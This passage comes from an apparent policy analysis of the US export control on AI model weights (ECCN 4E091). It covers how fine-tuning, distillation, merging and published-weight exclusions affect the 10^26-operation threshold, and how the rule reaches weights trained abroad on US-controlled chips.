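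The allowance has another odd result just below the threshold. It applies to fine-tuning "an AI model specified in ECCN 4E091", so the original must already be a controlled model. After pretraining, the example model had used only 9 × 10^25 operations. Adding 1.5 × 10^25 operations at a site in Brazil would produce a controlled model, which amounts to partly training one there. On a literal reading, the allowance wouldn't cover this, although the operator could have added 2.6 × 10^25 operations to the finished model. BIS probably didn't intend this.

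Paragraph 7 also doesn't specify how to treat repeated fine-tuning. If each fine-tuned version becomes the "original" for the next, three rounds of 25 percent would raise a model's total training compute from 1.05 × 10^26 to 2.05 × 10^26 operations. If the original is always the first model, all the rounds share one allowance of 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The word "original" favours the second reading, and so does the purpose of having a limit. The question matters in practice because some models are updated so often that it is unclear where one round of training ends and the next begins. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI coding software company Cursor, describes training its Composer models on users' interactions and releasing an improved version several times a day.

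### Who would have to know the count

The operator was responsible for staying within the limit, so it needed to know how many operations were used in the original training and in the fine-tuning. An operator working on its own model would have both figures, but one hosting another developer's model would have to ask the developer, who had no duty to answer under paragraph 7. BIS said in the preamble that an exporter using the licence exception had to tell the recipient an item's classification. Any 4E091 model took at least 10^26 operations to train, so an operator that knew only the classification could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning without exceeding the limit.

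Counting the fine-tuning would be harder, especially for a provider that rents out chips and can't see what its customers compute. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. On those figures, 2.6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning could take 37 million to 147 million H100-hours. A cautious provider could instead assume peak speed, at which a job in 16-bit arithmetic would need at least about 7.4 million H100-hours to reach the limit.

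A customer that reported its own count would still have to decide which operations to include. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the operations of reinforcement learning into generating attempts at problems, updating the weights, and running any model that scores the attempts. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report both the total and this breakdown. If only the updates count, a job with updates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations is within the 2.6 × 10^25 limit. Generating the attempts could add a third, as in the earlier example, and the total of 2.9 × 10^25 would be over the limit. The technical notes don't make clear which operations count for 4E091. BIS also wrote the notes' definitions "for the purposes of 4E091", so an operator would have to assume that they applied to paragraph 7.

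### A small model distilled from a controlled one

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student can be much smaller and still learn a good deal of the teacher's ability. The student's weights are new, so the running total for fine-tuning doesn't apply, but the note on synthetic data does.

Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion unpublished tokens, all written by the closed model that took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Because more than ten percent of that training uses one model's unpublished text, the developer also has to count the 10^25 operations used to write the text and the operations used to train the teacher. The student's own training is about 1% of the total, but the total is about 1.16 × 10^26, so the student is a controlled model.

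The result reverses if the same student trains on 10 trillion tokens of web text and then 1 trillion tokens from the teacher. The teacher's share is then 9%, so none of its training compute counts and the total is 1.3 × 10^24 operations. This second recipe is closer to how developers usually distill. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 models to DeepSeek-V3 during post-training (the stages after pretraining), according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Under a ten percent test, the teacher's compute would not count for distillation on that scale.

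The synthetic-data note is also hard to apply to newer methods. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in a single DeepSeek-V4 model through on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model generates the text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the teachers. The note covers data "generated by" another model. It is unclear whether the teachers' probabilities count as such data, or whether the student is the only data-generation model because it generates the text. The question wouldn't arise for V4, because DeepSeek published its weights, but it could determine whether the weights of a closed model near or above the threshold are controlled.

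### A merge of two models

Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. This generally works only when the models began as copies of the same base. BIS did not address merging in the technical notes, so how the rule treats merged models depends on the general definitions.

If one of the merged models is already controlled, the resulting model should be too, since a model trained with 10^26 operations contributed to every averaged weight. The classification is harder when neither model is controlled. Suppose a developer makes two versions of a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, one for mathematics and one for coding, and trains each for a further 6 × 10^24 operations. Counting the shared base once and both branches gives the merged model 1.02 × 10^26 operations, while counting only one branch gives it 9.6 × 10^25, which is below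 the threshold.

The first count fits the heading better because the merged weights depend on both branches. BIS's ban on double counting was written for synthetic data, but it also suggests adding all the compute and counting shared training once. Exempting merged weights on the ground that an average of two learned values was not itself "learned during training" would let a developer escape the control with a few minutes of arithmetic. A careful exporter would have used the higher count or asked BIS for a classification.

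### A private version of a published model

If a company fine-tunes a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and does not publish the result, the new model's total training compute is also above the threshold. The technical notes alone would make it a controlled model, but BIS added an exclusion in Note 1 to 4E091.

Under Note 1, a model derived from published weights stays outside the control unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. If the percentage refers to the published model's training, a company could add 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and still export its private version freely. If it added 3.5 × 10^25, its version would be controlled as a model trained with 1.55 × 10^26 operations, because the count includes the original pretraining.

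The reference to "Note 2" is ambiguous. It could mean Technical Note 2, which defines training operations, or the Note 2 that follows Note 1, which concerns the operations needed to match the most advanced published model. If it means the latter, the 25 percent would depend on the most advanced published model rather than the one the company fine-tuned.

BIS also gave a different fixed figure in the preamble, 2 × 10^25. On the first reading, the difference doesn't affect published models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since 25 percent of their training is more than 2.5 × 10^25, but it would affect some smaller ones. Adding 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 gives 1.02 × 10^26, which is excluded under Note 1 but controlled under the preamble. Note 1 prevails because it is part of the regulation.

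### Post-training has outgrown a 25 percent line

The 25 percent allowance was generous when BIS wrote the rule. DeepSeek-V3, released the month before, used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending it to longer passages, and 5,000 for post-training, which was 0.2% of the pretraining figure. Even o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

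Developers' later reports show much larger shares. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, a published model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that 85% of the model's total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That is about 5.7 times the compute used for the base model, and more than 20 times an allowance of 25% of the base model's compute.

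Cursor doesn't specify whether it measured operations or chip time. If it measured chip time, the share of operations would be lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Even with the most extreme values in Epoch AI's ranges, the additional training behind Composer 2.5 would be about 80% of the base model's operations. The same adjustment could lower Composer 1.5's share to about 14%, so it is less certain whether that model exceeds a 25% threshold.

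Cursor is also an unusual case, since it paid nothing for the Kimi pretraining and could put its whole budget into improving the model. Developers that pay for both pretraining and post-training still seem to spend more on pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining took most of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, a fully open model. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the developers ran each post-training stage several times to find the best settings. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total operations.

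Researchers disagree about how training compute will eventually be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits curves to small models and finds that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, with pretraining always receiving the most. Both results come from simplified settings, so neither is a firm guide to the largest models.

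A limit of 25 percent would therefore have stopped an operator outside the listed countries from doing what Cursor did, at least for Composer 2.5. It would have allowed training on the scale of o1's, even though that training made o1 far better than GPT-4o at graduate-level science questions. Because the limit depends on the size of the training job, it can allow small jobs that make a model much more capable.

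The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns because it needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from running the model with 100 times more. Epoch AI, which summarises the argument, considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. If Ord is right, paragraph 7 limited the less productive way of improving a controlled model's answers, since it left operators free to rent out chips for running models. The fine-tuning allowance would also have grown as developers added post-training, because the original model's compute count includes its own post-training. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and as many again of reinforcement learning would have allowed 4.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, half as many as its pretraining took.

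## The exclusions based on published weights

BIS wrote two exclusions into the notes to 4E091. Note 1 excluded published weights from the control, regardless of how many operations were used to train them. Note 2, the published-model comparison, also excluded some closed-weight models, on the theory that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

### What counts as published

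Note 1 relies on the EAR's general definition of published material, *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which also covers journal articles and software. Under this definition, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's five examples are subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy, libraries open to the public, distribution at open conferences, posting on a public website, and sending work to reviewers, researchers or conference organisers with the intention of making it public. A developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, fits the website example. BIS last amended the section in April 2024, so the same text applied in January 2025.

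Published weights are excluded from 4E091. The EAR's other licence requirements do not apply to them either, because published technology is not subject to the EAR.

The section has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays subject to the EAR after publication, and so do certain computer files for making guns when they are posted online. BIS could have added a third exception for the published weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it chose to leave those weights out of the control.

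BIS also had to reconcile publication with its conditions for validated end users. Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 required these operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave any interface that gave access to the weights. These conditions alone would have stopped an operator from posting its own model, so the supplement ends with an exemption. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, none of the supplement's provisions "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

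### Gated downloads, restrictive licences and leaks

A model that anyone can download under a permissive licence is plainly published. But many open-weight releases come with conditions, and section 734.7 doesn't mention model weights, so an exporter has to work out which conditions would keep a model from counting as published.

Some developers require users to fill in a form before downloading the weights. If the site approves everyone automatically, anyone who wants the weights can get them, much as with an open subscription. If the developer reviews the applications and rejects some, it is choosing its recipients, and the weights probably aren't published. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* is stricter. It describes a publicly accessible website as one "with no access controls", a test that even an automatic form might fail. However, Section 734.7 doesn't contain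 that phrase, and a university's guidance doesn't bind BIS.

Weights can apparently count as published even if people have to pay for them. Under older official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sellers needed no licence if the price didn't exceed the cost of production and distribution, or if a public library held a copy. The current definition refers to people who want to "obtain or purchase" the information and sets no price limit.

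Licences can make it harder to tell whether weights count as published. Terms that forbid certain uses, such as military ones, shouldn't affect publication, because users can still pass the weights on. Other licences put conditions on redistribution. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets users share the weights but requires them to pass on the licence terms, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. A strict reader could call the requirement to pass on the terms a restriction on further dissemination. But ordinary open-source software licences contain similar terms, and according to Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea*, the EAR generally exclude open-source software that is published and publicly available. The strict reading would put much of that software back under export control. A research licence that forbids passing the weights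 on at all clearly doesn't meet the definition of "published".

Weights can become public without their owner's consent. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had been giving only to approved researchers. Section 734.7 has no condition about who does the publishing. U.S. arms-export rules are stricter, as Centre Law Group explains, and exclude public information only if it became public in approved ways or with the State Department's authorisation. The contrast suggests that if someone stole a controlled model's weights and posted them on a file-sharing network, they would count as published under the EAR.

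The thief would still have made an unlicensed export by sending the file to a server abroad before posting it. A data-centre operator couldn't use a leak to excuse poor security either, because the exemption in Supplement No. 10 covers only "intentional" publication. Oddly, the developer would be free to send its stolen model anywhere.

Excluding published weights from control makes sense if copies are widespread, but publication under section 734.7 doesn't depend on how many people have found a file. GitHub, the code-sharing company, told the government in 2024 that even publicly posted content is obscure by default. Weights posted on a little-known site for an afternoon might legally count as published but still be worth protecting.

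BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations in January 2025, so at first none of these questions affected whether a particular model needed a licence. They could still matter through Note 2, because only a published model can serve as its standard for comparison.

### Why BIS left published weights alone

GitHub's remark comes from the public comments on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report that BIS cited twice in the preamble. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, published the report after the 2023 executive order on AI asked for an assessment of open weights.

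According to NTIA, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall them, keep its safeguards in place, see who is using them or block people who misuse them. But NTIA also found that open weights bring less well-resourced groups into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers and let people use a model without sending their data to another company.

The agency weighed these effects by asking what open weights add. A risk counted as "marginal" only if it met three conditions:

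- Open weights make it larger or smaller than closed models do.
- It exceeds the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models already available.

The last condition contains most of the reasoning behind Note 2. Restricting weights achieves little if equally capable weights are already public. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to release another.

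NTIA also noted that most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the weights have spread. This is a serious problem for BIS's wait-and-see policy. BIS wrote that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring. If monitoring had found a dangerous open model, BIS could have restricted later models but not that one, because its weights would already have been public.

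BIS gave two kinds of reason for its judgment. First, the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better algorithms that they kept secret. Second, more people can benefit from open weights. Small research groups can study the safety of open models, governments can examine the models for themselves, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. Only the developer, those who make a deal with the developer or a company deploying the model, and thieves can use a closed model's weights.

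### Publishing as a way out of the control

Note 1 created a strange incentive to publish weights. Suppose a U.S. developer wanted to send the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to a bank in Warsaw. Poland wasn't a listed country, so the developer would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial. The developer could instead have posted the weights on the internet without a licence, where anyone could download them, including the bank and the Chinese military.

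*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls open release an "escape hatch". CSIS worried mainly about countries outside the listed group. The rule covered models trained on U.S.-controlled chips unless their developers published them, which gave developers in India or the Gulf a reason to favour open models. CSIS expected China to gain influence as a result, because it was the most prolific contributor of open models. The rule was meant to protect an American lead, but it might have helped create a rival set of technologies.

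BIS could not control the distribution of weights already on thousands of computers, but it could more plausibly have controlled whether a U.S. company posted a new model. Such a company is within reach of U.S. law, and the gun-file exception shows that the EAR can cover something a person puts online. NTIA likewise thought that restrictions would work best on models that were not yet widely available. Transformer's report on a leaked draft of the rule, by contrast, said that BIS couldn't control the distribution of open weights even if it wanted to. A ban on publishing weights would also have invited a constitutional challenge. U.S. courts have treated computer source code as speech, and it is unsettled whether they would extend that protection to billions of numbers that no person wrote.

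Another reply is that publishing weights is expensive. A company that earns its money by selling access to a closed model won't give away a training run worth some $70 million to avoid a licence application. It also had less need to, because the licence exception for companies from listed countries covered many exports and the rule put no new limits on API access. This reply fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, but it fits Meta less well, since Meta earns its money from advertising, and it may not fit developers with state support. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, finds that Chinese government support has played a substantial role in the success of the country's open-weight models.

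BIS was in effect betting that companies with the most advanced weights would want to keep them secret, and the leading U.S. companies have mostly done so. That bet was less relevant to what would happen if open developers caught up on their own.

The argument returned in 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American closed models. Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against this. The White House then finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press argues that the campaign went too far and that federal review should cover open-weight models.

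Supporters of openness argue much as BIS did in 2025, but with more emphasis on competition between countries. Brookings (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that U.S. rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which gave American companies a shared base to build on. Neither argument addresses NTIA's concern that a release can't be reversed, but the two documents show that an exclusion like Note 1 has support well beyond the administration that wrote it.

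### How the published-model comparison works

BIS introduced Note 2 to reduce the burden on developers of closed models. According to the preamble, the exclusion covers closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, summarised this as a threshold that rises automatically as open models advance.

The text of Note 2 is more complicated than either description, because it compares numbers of operations. An exporter would have had to take four steps:

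1. Identify the most advanced published model in the world.
2. Measure how capable that model is, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).
3. Find the number of operations needed to train a model that capable, using the most efficient published training methods.
4. Compare that number with the operations used to train its own closed model. If its own count is lower, 4E091 doesn't control the weights.

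The exclusion depends on the compute used to train the exporter's model, and the model's performance is not tested. If matching the best published model would need 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is excluded even if secret algorithms have made it far stronger than the published one, while a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 stays controlled even if it is weaker. BIS wanted to free weaker models and used compute as a proxy for strength, as it did in the heading. Compute is a less reliable proxy here because the exclusion compares models from different developers, who often use very different methods.

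The second step depends on how the benchmarks are combined. Note 2 and the note to section 742.6(b)(14), which sets out how BIS would review licence applications for weights, both refer to an "aggregate". Section 748.3(f), on requests to BIS, refers to an "average". An average is one kind of aggregate, and the method used can change which model counts as more advanced. Suppose one published model scores 92% on an easy test and 60% on a hard one, while a second scores 84% and 66%. The simple averages are 76 and 75, so the first model is more advanced. Multiplying the scores and taking the square root, a common way to combine ratios, puts the second model ahead by 74.5 to 74.3. The two models could have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

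BIS didn't list the widely used benchmarks either. Benchmarks go out of date once models answer nearly every question correctly, and reasoning models score higher when they use more computation on each answer. Note 2 doesn't specify how much computation to allow.

Better algorithms complicate the third step because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The number needed to match a given published model should therefore fall over time, and an exporter could lose the exclusion without changing its model. To prevent this, BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The number can still rise when someone publishes a stronger model.

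A developer couldn't easily manipulate the number by publishing a wastefully trained model. The standard is the most advanced published model, and the count assumes the most efficient published methods, so a weak model that took 10^27 operations wouldn't change the number. The publisher's nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese company could loosen the U.S. control on American closed models by releasing a strong enough model.

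### Who could decide that a model was excluded

An exporter normally classifies its own goods. Under Note 2, it could classify a model itself by relying on guidance from BIS or on any published technical opinion from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a classification. The institute tested advanced AI for the Commerce Department, and the Energy Department runs national laboratories with large supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts.

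As worded, Note 2 required a company to rely on an official document before exporting its weights, so its own estimate from benchmarks wasn't enough. The preamble is looser. It says that self-classification "may" rely on guidance or an opinion, which could leave room for other evidence. Exporters would have had good reason to follow the stricter text, since the notes have legal force.

Section 748.3(f) covers requests for BIS to confirm that a model took fewer operations than the number needed to match the best published model. It refers exporters to the technical notes for instructions on classifying a model themselves, but those instructions are in Note 2. This small drafting error, together with the use of "average" and "aggregate", suggests that BIS drafted the parts of the exclusion separately.

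These procedures also limited how automatic the adjustment could be. A new open model might raise the threshold on the day of its release, but exporters couldn't rely on the change until an agency had worked out how many operations it would take to match the model. Unless the agencies published an opinion that applied to everyone, each company would have had to file its own request, and BIS could have had to answer the same question about the same model many times.

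### Three cases

In the simplest case, matching the best published model takes 4 × 10^25 operations, so Note 2 excludes closed models trained with fewer. The exclusion has no effect in this case, because the heading of 4E091 already leaves out models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Suppose it takes 3 × 10^26 training operations to match the best published model. Closed models trained with at least 10^26 but fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations would then no longer be controlled. By Epoch AI's estimates, a model like Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, would no longer need a licence, but one like Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, still would. Other parts of the rule would change too, because they refer to models "specified in" 4E091. For example, a validated end user could train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Brazil, which would require BIS's authorisation under the ordinary threshold.

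It is hard to say how many operations it takes to match an efficient published model. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might perform as well as closed models that took 3 × 10^26.

One answer is 5 × 10^25, because the developer has shown that this is enough. If it published its training recipe along with the weights, that recipe is probably the most efficient published method, which Note 2 requires exporters to use. But the exclusion would then stop well below 10^26, where the controls begin, and would exempt nothing. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence, even if it were weaker than the published one and, by BIS's own reasoning, nobody had an incentive to steal it.

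The other answer is 3 × 10^26 operations, the training compute needed before the new recipe. The purpose of the exclusion supports this answer, and so does the instruction that the number should not decrease with algorithmic improvements. That instruction would stop the more efficient model from lowering the number if an earlier published model had already set it at 3 × 10^26. But if no published model had reached that level of capability before, the instruction doesn't settle the question, because there was no earlier number to decrease.

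The table shows what each answer would mean for three closed models.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 | Closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1: 4 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Case 2: 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |
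| Case 3, using the published model's own count of 5 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Case 3, using the 3 × 10^26 that closed models took | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |

The first answer fits the words "most efficient 'published' methods" better, and the second makes more sense as policy. If the developer publishes its weights but keeps the recipe secret, the best published methods are older and less efficient, so the compute figure is higher and the exclusion covers more closed models. An exporter could hardly settle the question alone and would have had to ask BIS.

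For example, the compute that Epoch AI inferred from DeepSeek-v2's benchmark scores was more than four times what DeepSeek actually used. Both figures are reasonable answers to how many operations it takes to match DeepSeek-v2, though both are well below the threshold.

### DeepSeek and the first weeks of the rule

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. DeepSeek reported that R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, though a little behind on graduate-level science questions. BIS had just written in the rule's preamble that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. That was still true, but the gap was smaller than the preamble implied.

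The releases would not have moved the threshold, because both ways of estimating the compute needed to match the best published model give fewer than 10^26 operations. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An estimate based instead on o1, the closed model that R1 nearly matched, is about 4 × 10^25 operations, including o1's GPT-4o base as in the first case.

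The two numbers are still more than ten times apart, so the ambiguity in Note 2 existed from the start. It had no effect in January 2025 because both numbers were low.

### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance can drop. Five months earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek reported better results with less than a tenth as many. Much of the reduction came from the mixture-of-experts design, though, and a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

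Epoch AI measured the trend over a longer period and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 about 21 months later, the same gap as in the third case. The plausible range gives a gap of 13 to 36 months. The estimate covers pretraining and predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning, so it may not describe progress since then. However, the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations suggest that the compute needed is still falling.

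An export control on weights can weaken even if nobody steals or publishes them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models actors who compare the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The model is deliberately stylised, so it is better at explaining why controls weaken than at predicting when. Applied to 4E091, it suggests that the control could delay access to a capability but not prevent it, and that the length of the delay depends on progress that BIS cannot control.

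Note 2 addresses only part of this, because it loosens the control only when someone publishes a stronger model. If rivals find better algorithms but keep both the algorithms and the weights private, a closed model that falls behind them stays controlled. This makes sense, since someone might still want to steal its weights.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long the control on a closed model could serve its purpose. In January 2025 BIS attributed the gap to compute and secret algorithms but gave no figure for its size. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, states that open-weight models take "only a few months" to catch up with closed systems.

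Benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, an aggregate of mostly mathematics and coding tests would barely reflect DeepSeek-V3.2's narrower world knowledge. This matters under Note 2 because the published model's benchmark results set the level of capability that everything else depends on.

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are mostly Chinese, and include Moonshot's Kimi models and DeepSeek's V4 series. Their developers tend to use compute sparingly, and Stanford HAI describes a wide range of Chinese organisations that prioritise computationally efficient models. Mixture-of-experts designs keep the models' operation counts low. To reach 10^26 operations when training on 30 trillion tokens, a model would need about 560 billion active parameters, some 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

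If Note 2 were in force today, the third case would therefore probably apply. Based on the open developers' own methods, the number of operations needed would likely be below 10^26, so the exclusion would release no models from control. The number could be very different if it were based on the closed models they have matched. If they trail by a few months, they would be well past Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after about 5 × 10^26 operations of training. A closed model trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, as Grok-3 was, could then go anywhere without a licence. Under the first method, it would remain on the control list even though a user in Beijing could already download a better model.

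The choice also affects how long the control would last. BIS presented its framework as a way to stage the spread of advanced AI so that the government could understand each generation of models before the weights spread worldwide. If open models catch up in a few months and Note 2 follows their capability, closed weights would leave the control well within the 12-month lag that BIS set for the chip clusters of national validated end users. If Note 2 follows the open models' own compute, many closed weights would stay controlled long after open models had matched their capability.

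## Models trained outside the United States

A control limited to weights leaving the United States would have missed developers in other countries, including some of those most likely to catch up with American companies. It would also have given American companies a reason to train abroad, where BIS expected them to need large chip clusters. BIS therefore extended 4E091 to weights trained abroad on chips that U.S. export law already covered.

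Export law applies only to items that are "subject to the EAR". *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists four ways an item can get that status. It can originate in the United States, leave the United States, contain more than a minimal share of U.S. content, or be the "direct product" of U.S. technology or production equipment. The first three wouldn't normally apply to weights that a French company trained in Paris, so BIS relied on the fourth. Whether an item with that status needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it.

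### Rules written for factories

Foreign direct product rules usually cover one of two kinds of items. Some cover items that a foreign company made directly from specified U.S. technology, such as a part built to American blueprints. Others cover items from a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself a product of specified U.S. technology. The second kind of rule gives BIS authority over chips from a Taiwanese factory that uses American-designed machines.

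Until 2022, BIS kept these rules partly in a general prohibition and partly in a footnote to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) moved them into section 734.9 of the EAR. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*, the change also clarified that one definition of "major component" applied to all the rules, not only the Entity List rule. The November 2024 text of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including equipment for testing it.

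By then the section included separate rules for military items, Entity List companies, Russia and Belarus, advanced chips and supercomputers. Each rule applied only to certain destinations, buyers or uses. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, introduced the rule for weights as "yet another one."

### The conditions in section 734.9(l)

BIS put the new rule in paragraph (l). Weights trained abroad were subject to the EAR if they met four conditions:

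1. The weights fell under 4E091.
2. A "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States produced them.
3. That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and belonged to one of nine entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them.
4. The weights were destined for any location in the world.

The fourth condition excluded nothing. The neighbouring rule for advanced chips applies only if there is "knowledge" of where a chip is going, but BIS also included no such requirement for weights. Weights could therefore be subject to the EAR even if the developer did not know that its chips were subject to them.

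In practice, this left two tests, the 10^26 count and a chip test. The count includes all training operations, whatever chips performed them. The chip test depends mainly on entry 3A090, which covers any chip with a TPP (BIS's measure of computing power) of at least 4,800. It also covers some less powerful chips that have high computing power for their area. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

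Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to fall just below the limits in 3A090. Weights trained only on H20s would not have met the chip test, however many operations the training took. BIS wrote that training with more than 10^26 operations "is not possible without advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). Leading developers did use such chips, but enough less powerful chips could also reach that total. An H20 performs about 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 in about six and a half months.

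### Treating a cluster as a plant

A plant is ordinarily a factory, but a computing cluster makes nothing physical. So BIS explained in the preamble that chips, servers and other equipment in the nine entries would count as "major components" of a plant, regardless of who owned them, because they are critical to producing weights.

The EAR could reach model weights through several steps. A factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American machinery, or from a design drawn up with American software, so the chip is subject to the EAR. A company in Paris installs the chip as a major component of a plant and trains a model on it, so the weights are subject to the EAR too. The older plant rules stopped one step earlier, with the goods the factory made. They also required the plant to be the direct product of specified U.S. technology, whereas paragraph (l) required only that it be subject to the EAR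 and on the list. A developer could therefore rely on its chips' legal status without finding out how they were made.

Critics could have objected that training a model isn't "production". The EAR distinguishes production from development, which covers the stages before serial production, such as design. Training resembles development in some ways, since it happens once and the finished weights are then copied. If training is development, a chip used for training isn't obviously equipment for "production". But BIS had explained what it meant by the term, and it could have amended the definition if challenged.

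The chain also required a change to the chip rule. Before January 2025, that rule covered foreign-made advanced chips only if they were going to listed countries or to companies headquartered in a country of concern. The list included China and the Gulf states but not France, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Paris could be outside the EAR. BIS replaced the list with the word "worldwide".

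This left some doubt about chips already in Paris. The chip rule depends on where a chip is "destined", and that word doesn't clearly apply to a chip that a French company installed in 2024. The only saving clause concerned shipments in transit on 15 May 2025. A French developer could have argued that its older chips, and the weights trained on them, were outside U.S. jurisdiction unless the chips had some other link to the United States, such as passing through an American warehouse. A cautious developer would have assumed that the rule covered them.

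### Four developers

Suppose four developers each train a closed model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, the total in the earlier worked example, and none of the exclusions applies.

If a French company trains a model in France on new Nvidia chips, the weights are subject to the EAR. The company can keep them on its own servers without a licence, because that isn't an export, reexport or transfer. Giving a copy to a French carmaker is an in-country transfer, which requires a licence unless the carmaker's storage meets BIS's security standards, in which case the licence exception for weights applies. Selling the weights to a bank in Warsaw is a reexport to a company from outside the listed countries, so BIS would presume denial of a licence, even though both companies are in the European Union and the weights have never been in the United States. The bank's French subsidiary couldn't receive them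 under the exception either, because its parent is Polish. Sending the weights to an American customer needs no licence, because that isn't a reexport.

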